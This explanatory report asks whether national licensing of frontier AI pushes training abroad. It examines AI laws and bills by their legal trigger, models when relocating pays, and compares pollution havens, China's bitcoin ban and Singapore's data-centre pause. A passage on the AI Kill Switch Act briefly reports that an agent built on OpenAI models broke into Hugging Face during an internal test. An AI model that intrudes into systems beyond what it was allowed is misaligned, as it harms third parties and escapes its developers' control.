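# Does national licensing of frontier AI push development to less regulated countries?

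## What is the claim that licensing drives AI development abroad?

National licensing of frontier AI would require a company to get government approval before it trains or releases one of the most capable AI models. Opponents argue that a country acting alone would gain little, because developers would move their training to China, the Gulf states or an offshore subsidiary, and the country would lose investment, expertise and influence over the technology. People make the same argument against much lighter requirements, and one of its fullest statements comes from a dispute over copyright.

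That dispute took place in Britain, where the government was consulting on whether companies may copy protected works to train AI models. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that developers decide where to train by "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that complex, expensive requirements give them reasons to train elsewhere. It said investment in data centres would flow to countries whose laws encourage it, and researchers would gather where the training happened. If Britain demanded more disclosure than other countries, OpenAI said, developers would probably give its market a lower priority, and if the law left them unsure whether they could run their models there, they might leave. OpenAI's *Our response to the UK’s copyright consultation* (2025), posted with the submission, reduces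 the argument to a slogan: "Laws are set by nations but technologies are borderless."

OpenAI was making predictions about its own industry while lobbying for a broad copyright exception. The consultation form asked respondents to quantify the effects on their organisation where possible, but OpenAI gave no figures. It also listed planning rules and energy costs, along with the law, as factors that make a country attractive for training, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to the law.

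### Training runs, thresholds and licences

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To make one, a developer feeds a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. Later stages reward the model for useful answers or for solving problems. The whole process, called a training run, can last several months. It produces a file of weights that anyone who has it can copy and, with enough chips, run.

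Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Laws often set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. An AI chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 25,000 such chips would need a little under four months. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) calculate that the compute used to train the most capable models grew 786-million-fold between 2010 and May 2024. They suggest 10^26 as a possible threshold for a British law, because a compute threshold is simple and would fit with the American and European approaches.

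Crossing such a line can have quite different consequences. A compute obligation is a duty that follows from using or supplying large amounts of computing power, such as reporting a training run or identifying a cloud customer. The developer tells the authorities and carries on. Licensing is stricter, since the developer must wait for permission. (In the copyright debate "licence" has another meaning, the permission of whoever owns the text or picture.)

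In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early and detailed proposal for licensing. The two dozen authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one. They argued for adding a development licence because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because companies use models internally long before the public sees them. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and possibly excessive for the models of 2023.

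A developer could avoid the simplest kind of training licence by training abroad, because it binds only those who train in the country. The developer would still need a release licence to sell or offer the model in that country, wherever it was trained. No country is known to run a full licensing system for training, so the evidence on relocation comes from related cases such as copyright, reporting duties, rules on release and the history of other industries. Each of these only partly resembles a training licence.

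### The parts that can move separately

Moving AI development "abroad" can mean several things, because the parts of a company can move separately. A developer can move its legal headquarters by setting up a new parent company in another country, without relocating any engineers. Whether that frees it from licensing depends on how far the law still applies to the people and companies behind the new parent. Researchers move slowly, need visas and may refuse to go. The data centres used for training stay where they are, but a developer can rent chips in another country and operate them remotely from its existing office. Model weights could be sent across a border in hours, subject to security and export law. A developer can also choose where to sell, withholding a model from a country where it has offices or selling in one where it has none.

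British copyright law gives AI developers a reason to train models abroad, but not to move their headquarters or stop selling in Britain. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the position after the picture agency Getty Images went to court over AI training. A developer that trains in the UK on protected works without permission would probably face successful infringement claims. A developer that trains elsewhere and then brings the model into the UK avoids those claims, provided that the model does not store or reproduce the works.

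The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* treats existing copyright law as a significant constraint on competitive general-purpose training in the UK. One of its options would require copyright licences in all cases and add market-access measures, so that the rules would no longer depend only on where training happened. The assessment is good evidence that a rule tied to the place of training can discourage training there, though it doesn't measure how many training runs Britain would otherwise have hosted.

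### Four claims under one name

Opponents of licensing tend to conflate four claims. A person can accept one and reject the rest, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers relocate | A developer under a new rule moves its training, staff or headquarters, similar developers outside the rule stay put, and power, chips and capital do not explain the difference | Developers under the rule go on training in the country after it takes effect |
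| New investment goes elsewhere | Spending on data centres, hiring and new companies falls behind that of similar countries once the rule is in prospect | Spending keeps pace, or the gap opened before anyone proposed the rule |
| Foreign rivals gain although nobody moves | Compliance delays domestic models, and rivals catch up faster than they were doing already | Compliance costs little next to training, or the rivals face comparable rules |
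| The threat of leaving weakens the rules | Legislators soften a draft after a threat and give the threat as their reason | Legislators pass the draft intact, or soften it for unrelated reasons |

Relocation, in which an existing developer moves its training, staff or headquarters to another country, is the easiest to check because it leaves a record in leases, payrolls and company registrations. Training abroad counts as relocation only if the developer used to train at home. *Permission to learn*, a paper from the British think tank Onward, argues that major developers, including British ones, train their models abroad because Britain lacks a clear copyright exemption. That may be right, but a company that never had cheap power or enough chips at home would have trained abroad under any copyright law. Testing the argument requires comparing where companies trained before and after a change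 in the law, or comparing Britain with a country that has similar power prices and different rules.

A country can also lose AI development without any developer leaving, if the next data centre is built elsewhere or a researcher founds her company elsewhere. OpenAI's argument relied heavily on this possibility. It wrote that large infrastructure projects tie up capital and people for a long time, and it credited American copyright exceptions with making its investment in the United States possible, pointing to Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres there. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the data centre a country failed to get. Comparisons have to run over years, and they should use money spent, since companies announce more than they build.

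When rules slow domestic firms and foreign ones catch up, nothing moves abroad. Counting departures therefore can't test this claim, which depends on how much delay the rules cause and what else holds the foreign firms back. This claim and the one about investment both describe displacement, in which development grows abroad at the regulating country's expense even though no developer moves.

The claim about threats to leave is hard to test because it can be true even if no company leaves, since a legislature that gives in removes the reason to go. The evidence has to come from the history of the drafting, which rarely shows clearly why rules changed. The UK government began its copyright consultation preferring an exception from which rightsholders could opt out. OpenAI opposed that design as too restrictive and mentioned leaving the market. WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response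 to AI and copyright report* (2026) records that the government has since dropped its preference. This doesn't show that the threat worked, because the plan also faced the opposite complaint. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the parliamentary committee concerned, welcomed the change and objected that the plan was unfair to rightsholders. Governments may also soften rules without hearing any threat. Ritchie and colleagues expected the Labour government, which had promised the highest sustained growth in the G7, to avoid strict rules on AI development that might deter investors.

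### Who holds which view

OpenAI has explicitly made at least three of the four arguments, though in different documents. Its best-known phrase, "regulatory arbitrage", comes from a filing to the White House by its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), not from the British submission. The phrase normally means arranging a business so that the lighter of two sets of rules applies to it. Lehane instead wrote that China can benefit from the arbitrage that American states create when they pass their own AI laws, because those laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is the claim about rivals, and it does not involve developers moving abroad. He proposed a federal law to override state rules on the security of frontier models, paired with voluntary cooperation between developers and the federal government.

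Five months later, Lehane (2025) combined two of the claims in a letter to the governor of California, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He warned that a liability regime could push start-ups and smaller developers out of the state, and that Chinese companies would benefit from inconsistent rules on their American competitors. The letter contains no evidence for either claim. Lehane did not oppose every rule, and asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. His objection was to duplicate rules, so it would not obviously apply to a single national licence.

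The most direct reply is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at Peking University. It disputes the "low drag" assumption that safety oversight slows developers so much that a country must give it up to stay competitive. Abiri says OpenAI warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight. But on the page he cites from the White House filing, Lehane made only the narrower point about China and state laws, so Abiri merges the same claims as the people he criticises.

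Abiri's counter-evidence is uneven. He is right that Chinese developers also face rules. Since 2023 China has required security assessments before developers offer generative AI to the public, and Baidu held back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while officials completed one. He also reports that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Abiri draws too on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. He also mentions a survey in which 43 percent of British founders told the industry group Tech Nation that they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. The group's evidence stressed shortages of talent and growth capital, which is consistent with Bradford's explanation, but the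 survey figure doesn't show how many founders would actually move.

His examples of regulation speeding business up are weaker. IBM reported that common standards for tracing the origin of data cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, but this concerns a company's internal paperwork. Firms that completed tests in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been more promising to begin with. Neither case involved a regulator with the power to forbid a large training run.

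Some supporters of regulation share part of this worry. Ritchie and colleagues favour a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain, and their co-author Markus Anderljung also helped to write the 2023 licensing proposal. But they warn that Britain's small market leaves it open to "regulatory flight". Companies might stop serving British customers if Britain made demands that they do not already meet elsewhere. They could do this without changing where they train their models. Companies are more likely to comply with a larger market's rules. They sometimes adopt European Union rules worldwide because the European market is too valuable to give up and they do not want to maintain two products, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Ritchie and colleagues consider a London effect less likely. They conclude that Britain should write less onerous rules, and they add that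 most of the economic gain from AI will come from using it, which weakens the case for doing whatever it takes to attract developers.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold take neither side and treat the question as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its law beyond its borders, and companies may then withdraw from the market. Companies are more likely to comply when evading is more burdensome than complying, or when they fear a harsher response later. When several countries are involved, companies can also play one government off against another, which explains how their threats could work. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold name the French developer Mistral as having had some success in shifting European rules towards its own interests.

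*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) suggests that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which removed several safety and transparency measures, could encourage companies to shift operations to the United States from stricter countries. The American debate, by contrast, is mostly about companies leaving. The paper describes a trade-off in which governments that tolerate different rules elsewhere invite arbitrage, while those that insist on their own rules everywhere fragment the market. Lancieri and colleagues expect considerable fragmentation, with cooperation where it is worthwhile, but their model is stylised and does not quantify these effects. Whether a developer would comply, evade or leave depends on which part of its business the rule covers and how much it would cost to move that part.

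## Which rules could a developer escape by moving, and when would it pay?

Moving frees a developer from a rule only if it changes the rule's legal trigger, which is the fact that brought the developer under the rule. Rules for frontier AI can use four triggers: where the developer trains the model, where it sells the model, who controls the company, and where its chips come from. Moving a training run abroad changes only the first.

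Suppose an American company moves the training of its next model from Texas to Norway. Its headquarters and engineers stay in San Francisco, most of its customers are still American, and the Norwegian data centre uses chips from Nvidia, an American company. If the United States required a licence only for training runs on its soil, the company would no longer need a licence. It would still need one if the requirement covered all American developers, or all models sold in the United States. It would also have to meet any conditions the United States attached to the export of the chips.

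To escape the other triggers, the company would have to give up more. It could try to avoid a rule about control by putting itself under a foreign parent, but lawmakers can write the rule so that it covers the company even then. A rule about sale applies to foreign and domestic developers alike, so the company could avoid it only by not offering the model in that country, or by offering it there late. A rule about chips applies to whoever buys or rents them, so the company would need equally good chips from a supplier outside American control.

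Moving doesn't get a developer below a size threshold either. California's main frontier law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts the model). A developer that did half the training in Norway and half in Texas would have to count both halves.

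### Laws in force

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for the most capable models, which it usually identifies by whether their training used more than 10^25 operations. A French developer that moved its training to Texas but still sold in Europe would owe the same duties as before, as does an American developer that sells in Europe but has never trained a model there.

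China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, also apply according to where a service is offered. They cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it there. Baidu waited six months for a security assessment before launching its chatbot, and training the model in Singapore would therefore not have shortened the wait.

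SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. The definition doesn't mention where the training takes place. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million have further duties, according to a law firm's account on JD Supra. California can enforce the law only against companies with some connection to the state, but most leading American developers have their headquarters or large offices there.

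New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a developer could escape it only by both training elsewhere and keeping its model out of the state. Illinois approved a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Illinois law requires outside evaluation, while the final versions of the California and New York laws leave it optional.

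These state laws also give developers little reason to leave. They mainly require developers to assess and reduce severe risks and to publish how they do so. CSIS found that the states' most burdensome proposals failed and that the laws that passed resemble what the industry was already doing. Avoiding them would spare a company some staff time, publicity and legal exposure, but not months of waiting for a permit.

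As of December 2026, no country appears to require government approval before a developer trains a model. The United States considered requiring a review before release after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. According to CSIS, the executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. Even a compulsory review would have applied to release, so a developer could not have escaped it by training abroad.

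### Bills and drafts in the United States

Several federal proposals go further than the state laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill, covers an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. Developers could train without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer and its affiliates to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's licensing system is for the outside organisations that would assess the largest developers.

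The bill has no test based on where training happened, so the company in the example would probably remain under it in Norway, but how far the government could enforce it there is somewhat uncertain. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough. If the Secretary ordered the company to stop its Norwegian run, the company could argue that Congress never authorised such an order. The government could reply that the order applied to the people directing the run from San Francisco.

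The developer could also try to stay under the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds. Stricter duties begin at $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, and the strictest at $10 billion, alongside revenue tests. The Act counts only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce", so a developer might claim that money its foreign subsidiary paid to foreign suppliers doesn't count. It would be hard to exclude large amounts of spending this way, because buying American chips or sending money from an American parent is itself foreign commerce.

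The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. The computing used to develop the system must also be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, so a developer could not fall below that threshold by training where electricity is cheap.

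This bill does not cover a model that a developer keeps to itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach that preceded the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, began in an internal test with an unreleased model. A licence to release would leave the same gap, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues also proposed a licence to develop. Rules about sale are hard to escape by moving, but they come too late for dangers that arise before release. Supporters of licensing can address those dangers with rules about development, but a developer may be able to escape these by taking the development abroad.

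The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a rule on training itself. According to a summary from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, one of the sponsors, nobody could develop or deploy AI that matched or exceeded human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone who tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a court dissolves it. It's unclear from the summary whether the ban would cover an American company's training run in Norway. The Act relies on international agreements and export controls to prevent development elsewhere, which suggests that the sponsors don't expect a domestic ban to be enough.

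Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to obtain a federal charter. Those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't define "AI company". It is therefore unclear whether a foreign developer that served American customers over the internet would need a charter. A company that trained its models abroad but still operated in the United States would not escape the charter requirement. It might also have to choose between owning models and owning data centres, because the plan would not let it own both.

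Anthropic has circulated a draft bill among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft builds on an earlier framework, which covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a severe and near-term risk. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so its proposal is evidence of what one large developer would accept, though it may have set the limits with its own interests in mind. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September, before any text was public, that senators were negotiating another bill that would let the government block unsafe releases.

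Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres in the United States until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. A developer could avoid the halt by building in another country. But the bill would also limit exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, so moving would work only in some places.

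Existing American chip rules are mainly meant to keep the best chips from China, but they show how a chip trigger can work abroad. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Congress is considering a permanent ban on such remote access. The US government could in principle make a safety licence a condition for using American chips, but no current rule does so.

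Nearly all the federal proposals are far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now reworking it. Her office's original *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the Act would replace, but her November outline would keep state laws stricter than the federal one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for frontier safety laws, but describes the laws' scope and timing as uncertain under a Republican president. Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

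| Law or proposal | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Would training abroad escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale: putting a model on the EU market | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Sale: offering a service to the public in mainland China | In force since August 2023 | No |
| California SB 53 | Control: being the developer of a model above 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | No, for a company with a presence in California |
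| New York RAISE Act | Place or sale: developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Only if the model also stays out of New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably control, on the Californian pattern | Approved in 2026 | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Control, with a link to American commerce | In House committees; one sponsor is rewriting it | Probably not, though courts might limit orders about foreign training |
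| AI Kill Switch Act | Sale: operating a system and offering it to others | In the House Homeland Security Committee | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or deploying; geographic reach unclear | Introduced in September, according to Crowell & Moring | Unclear |
| Jayapal's charter plan | Control and sale: operating as an AI company in the United States, and releasing high-risk systems | A framework; no bill introduced | No |
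| Anthropic's draft bill | Control: being a developer above the size limits | A private draft | Probably not |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Place: building data centres in the United States | In committee since March | Yes, where chip exports remain legal |

The table weakens the opponents' simplest argument, that a developer can avoid the rules by training elsewhere. It doesn't refute the argument, because a future training licence could depend on where a model is trained, and a developer might leave if the savings were large enough.

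### When moving pays

Moving makes financial sense if it avoids more cost than it creates over the period that the developer cares about:

years × (compliance cost + delay cost avoided) > one-off moving cost + years × (extra running cost abroad + profit lost at home)

Only costs that the move really removes belong on the left. A developer that still has to comply after moving has avoided nothing.

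The following figures are for a hypothetical developer. Paperwork and testing required by the rules cost it $100 million a year. The rules also delay its main model by three months each year, and each month of delay costs it $500 million in profit, so the rules cost it $1.6 billion a year. Moving its training abroad would cost $2 billion once, and running costs there would be the same as at home. Its home market yields $10 billion in profit a year.

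If the rules depend on where a model is trained, the developer can move and keep selling at home. It recovers $1.6 billion in the first year, breaks even after 15 months, and is $1.2 billion ahead by the end of the second year.

If the rules depend on the place of sale, moving wastes $2 billion, because the developer still has to comply and wait three months. It could avoid the rules by stopping sales in its home market, but it would give up $10 billion a year to save $1.6 billion, and it wouldn't need to move its training to do so.

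Most of the saving in the example comes from avoiding the delay. The next table varies the length of the delay and keeps the other figures the same, then adds a case in which running costs abroad are $500 million a year higher.

| Delay each year | Yearly cost of the rules | Time to recover the moving cost | The same, with higher running costs abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1bn | 20 years | Never |
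| One month | $0.6bn | 3 years 4 months | 20 years |
| Three months | $1.6bn | 1 year 3 months | 1 year 10 months |
| Six months | $3.1bn | 8 months | 9 months |

Without any delay, the developer would need 20 years to get its money back, and few companies plan that far ahead. If it discounts future savings at 10 percent a year, it never does, because $100 million a year for ever is worth only $1 billion today. With a six-month delay, it recovers the cost within the first year, even if it pays more to run the data centre.

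Moving is less likely to pay under a place-of-sale rule, because the developer would have to give up the home market to escape it. On these figures, the rules would cost the developer $6.1 billion even if the delay lasted a full year, while leaving would cost it $10 billion. If the delay affects only sales at home, a developer normally does better to wait than to leave for good. The exception is when the government refuses approval altogether, because the developer then loses the home profit on that model whether it stays or leaves.

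The example may understate the appeal of escaping a training licence. A training licence delays the model itself, and therefore sales everywhere, whereas a release licence delays sales in only one country. Suppose the developer earned twice as much abroad as at home, so that a month of delay cost it $1.5 billion. A three-month wait would raise the yearly cost of the rules to $4.6 billion, and the developer would recover the cost of moving in a little over five months. Opponents of licensing have their strongest argument here, provided that the licence takes months and applies only to training inside the country.

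No American law or bill with a published text imposes a general waiting period of that kind. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could suspend a model for up to 45 days with a provisional order and another 90 days with a final order, which it could renew. At $500 million a month, a 135-day suspension would cost about $2.2 billion. But the government would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that saw a one-in-twenty chance of such a suspension each year would expect to lose only about $110 million a year. Even counting the savings on paperwork, it would need more than nine years to recover the cost of moving, if moving helped at all.

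A developer could also stay and break the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single continuing breach of the ordinary duties could cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is much less than the $1.6 billion in the example. But each additional breach could add another fine, and a court could order the developer to comply. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These risks probably rule out open defiance for most companies. If the only penalty were a small fixed fine, though, a developer would have little reason to spend more than that on moving.

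The developer also has to guess how long the law will stay unchanged. If the government replaced a place-of-training rule with a place-of-sale rule one year after the move, the developer would have recovered only $1.6 billion of its $2 billion, and it would have to comply from then on. Lancieri and colleagues model a similar situation, in which a government can respond to evasion by extending its law abroad. A developer that expects this has less reason to move.

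The $2 billion moving cost matters only if the developer already has somewhere to train at home. A company that is about to build its next data centre can build it abroad from the start, and may pay little or nothing extra to do so. Even a modest place-of-training rule could then send new investment abroad. The choice depends on whether the rule costs more per year than the other differences between the two sites, such as electricity prices. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour is worth about $88 million a year, nearly as much as all the paperwork and testing in the example. The full $1.6 billion, which includes the three months of delay, would equal a difference of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the entire price most American factories pay for electricity.

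## What happened when other industries faced stricter rules at home?

The developer in that example knew what the rules and the move would cost. Real companies have to guess, and researchers can only study what those companies did afterwards. Four groups of companies that faced stricter rules at home can be compared with AI developers: American factories, Chinese Bitcoin miners, data centre companies in Singapore, and drug makers in the United States and Europe.

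### Polluting factories

The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that as trade becomes cheaper, polluting industries will concentrate in countries with weak environmental rules. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004) called this one of the most hotly debated predictions in international economics. A more modest claim, the pollution haven effect, is that stricter rules make a country's polluting industries less competitive, so the country imports more of the goods they make or exports fewer. Research generally supports the effect but has found no clear evidence for the hypothesis. The equivalent for AI would be a country losing some training to places with lighter rules but keeping most of the industry.

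Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Mexico and Canada. Earlier studies had mostly compared industries at a single point in time, and many found no effect of pollution rules on trade. When Levinson and Taylor made the same kind of comparison, they found that the US imported more from Canada in industries with high pollution control costs, but not from Mexico. This seemed the opposite of what would happen if production moved to countries with laxer rules, because Canada was a rich country with supposedly tight rules and Mexico's were presumably laxer. They thought the likely reason was that Canada has an advantage in natural resources, which are dirty to process, and Mexico in cleaner work that needs a lot of labour.

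They then followed about 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986, which removes the influence of any advantage that stayed the same. Net imports (imports minus exports) from both countries grew faster in the industries whose pollution costs grew faster.

Even this comparison could understate the effect. If the dirtiest factories in an industry close because of the rules, the industry's average spending on pollution control falls as its imports rise. Levinson and Taylor therefore also predicted each industry's costs from changes in the states where it operated, such as changes in incomes and in pollution from other industries. With this method, they estimated that a 1 percent rise in pollution costs increased net imports by about 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada. The table compares the predicted effect with the growth in all trade, in 1982 dollars.

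| Industries and trading partner | Rise in net imports due to pollution costs | Growth in imports and exports together | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average industry, Mexico | $14m | $154m | 9% |
| Average industry, Canada | $79m | $601m | 13% |
| 20 industries with the largest cost increases, Mexico | $82m | $143m | 57% |
| 20 industries with the largest cost increases, Canada | $453m | $595m | 76% |

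The average industry spent only 1.2 percent of its value added (roughly, revenue minus the cost of materials) on running pollution controls. In the 20 industries where this share grew most, it rose by 2.7 percentage points over the period, and the effect on trade was much larger. Levinson and Taylor warn that an estimate based on average industries may be inaccurate for extreme ones. Their simpler method, which uses the reported costs directly, gives 26 and 51 percent for those 20 industries.

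The study measured trade and did not track factories, so it can't show whether companies moved. Imports from Mexico can rise because an American company opened a plant there or because a Mexican competitor grew. The variables that Levinson and Taylor used to predict costs also failed a standard test of whether they are unrelated to other causes of trade. The direction of the effect was the same in every variation they tried, but its exact size is uncertain.

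Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the wider research in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* and concluded that environmental rules can reduce trade, employment, productivity and the number of plants where they apply in the short run, especially in a small group of industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But these effects are small relative to general trends in production. Companies also choose sites for their workers, transport links, raw materials and nearness to customers, and a cost of 1 percent seldom outweighs all of these.

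The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* estimates that Europe's carbon market cut carbon emissions by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012, and that its economic effects were either insignificant or positive. But companies received most of their permits free in those years, so this is evidence about a rule that cost them little.

### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

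Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to guess numbers, and the first to guess correctly adds the next block of transactions and earns new bitcoin. The reward is the same anywhere, so miners go where electricity is cheap. The machines are small, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) prices a modern one at $6,318.

Chinese bitcoin miners were used to moving. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) describes how they took their equipment from Xinjiang to Sichuan each rainy season to use cheap hydropower. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the season to 61.1 percent at its peak.

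China's government announced a crackdown in late May 2021 and had banned all mining by June. The Cambridge centre estimated each country's share of the world's mining power from the locations that miners' computers reported to four mining pools (groups of miners who share rewards).

| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
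| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

The computing power used to mine Bitcoin worldwide fell by 38 percent in June 2021. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, notes that this was roughly China's share before its crackdown on mining, which suggests that the country's miners all switched off at once. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the network had regained nearly all its lost power by 21 December and reached a record high in February 2022.

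China's ban on bitcoin mining is the clearest known case of a national rule driving computing hardware abroad, and the move took about six months. But the ban explains only part of the shift, because China's share had already dropped by almost 30 percentage points before it, while the American and Kazakh shares had multiplied. Some of the machines that went into service abroad also came from outside China. Inquirer's *US becomes largest bitcoin mining center as China ban bites* reported that larger Chinese miners were moving, with logistical difficulty, while manufacturers turned to customers in North America and Central Asia. The country shares do not distinguish between machines moved from China and new ones sold to buyers elsewhere.

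Mining in China also partly came back, or had never stopped. China's reported share went from zero in August to 22.3 percent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thought this rise was too fast to be real, since miners would have needed time to find or build hidden sites on that scale. It thought many had kept working throughout, hiding their location with foreign proxy servers, and then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones. If so, the zero was wrong, and a better estimate is that the ban cut China's share by about half. The miners who stayed used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

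China still has a sizeable share five years later. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts it at 12.2 percent, behind the United States at 36.7 percent and Russia at 17.2 percent. These are estimates by Luxor, a mining services company, and are not directly comparable with the Cambridge ones. Kazakhstan has dropped to eleventh place. Its power grid began to fail within months of miners moving there to escape China's rules, and the government responded with higher taxes, electricity rationing and a crackdown on unregistered miners.

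### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 without passing a law. According to BeBeez, companies learned of the pause when they could no longer get permits, and the government acknowledged it only in late 2020. The government stopped approvals because of the energy data centres use. Addleshaw Goddard (2025) reports that they used about 7 percent of the country's electricity in 2020. Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) gives their total capacity in 2021 as about 1,000 megawatts.

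Singapore cautiously resumed data centre approvals in 2022. Savills' *Sustainability is paramount for Singapore's next gen data centres* (2022) describes a trial phase of at most three approvals, each for 10 to 30 megawatts. The government eventually awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators, according to Reed Smith.

Meanwhile, data centre supply in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore, multiplied by 100 in five years to nearly 1,600 megawatts, according to DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024). Most of that total was in projects that were under construction or still needed land, power or permits. The figures imply that Johor had only about 16 megawatts, built or planned, when the pause began.

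The pause probably helped start this. Before 2019, Johor had plenty of land and cheaper power than Singapore, but companies had shown little interest. Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) dates their interest to the pause. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that local businesses were booming because of data centre projects that would once have gone to Singapore.

The pause is much less likely to explain how large Johor became. Singapore has little spare land or power, and could hardly have fitted another 1,600 megawatts next to the 1,000 it had. When it decided to expand in May 2024, the target was at least 300 megawatts, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*. That is less than a fifth of what Johor had built or planned by then. Demand for computing rose across the region in these years, partly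 because of AI, and Batam in Indonesia and Bangkok also became data centre hubs. Johor also drew Chinese developers for reasons that had little to do with Singapore.

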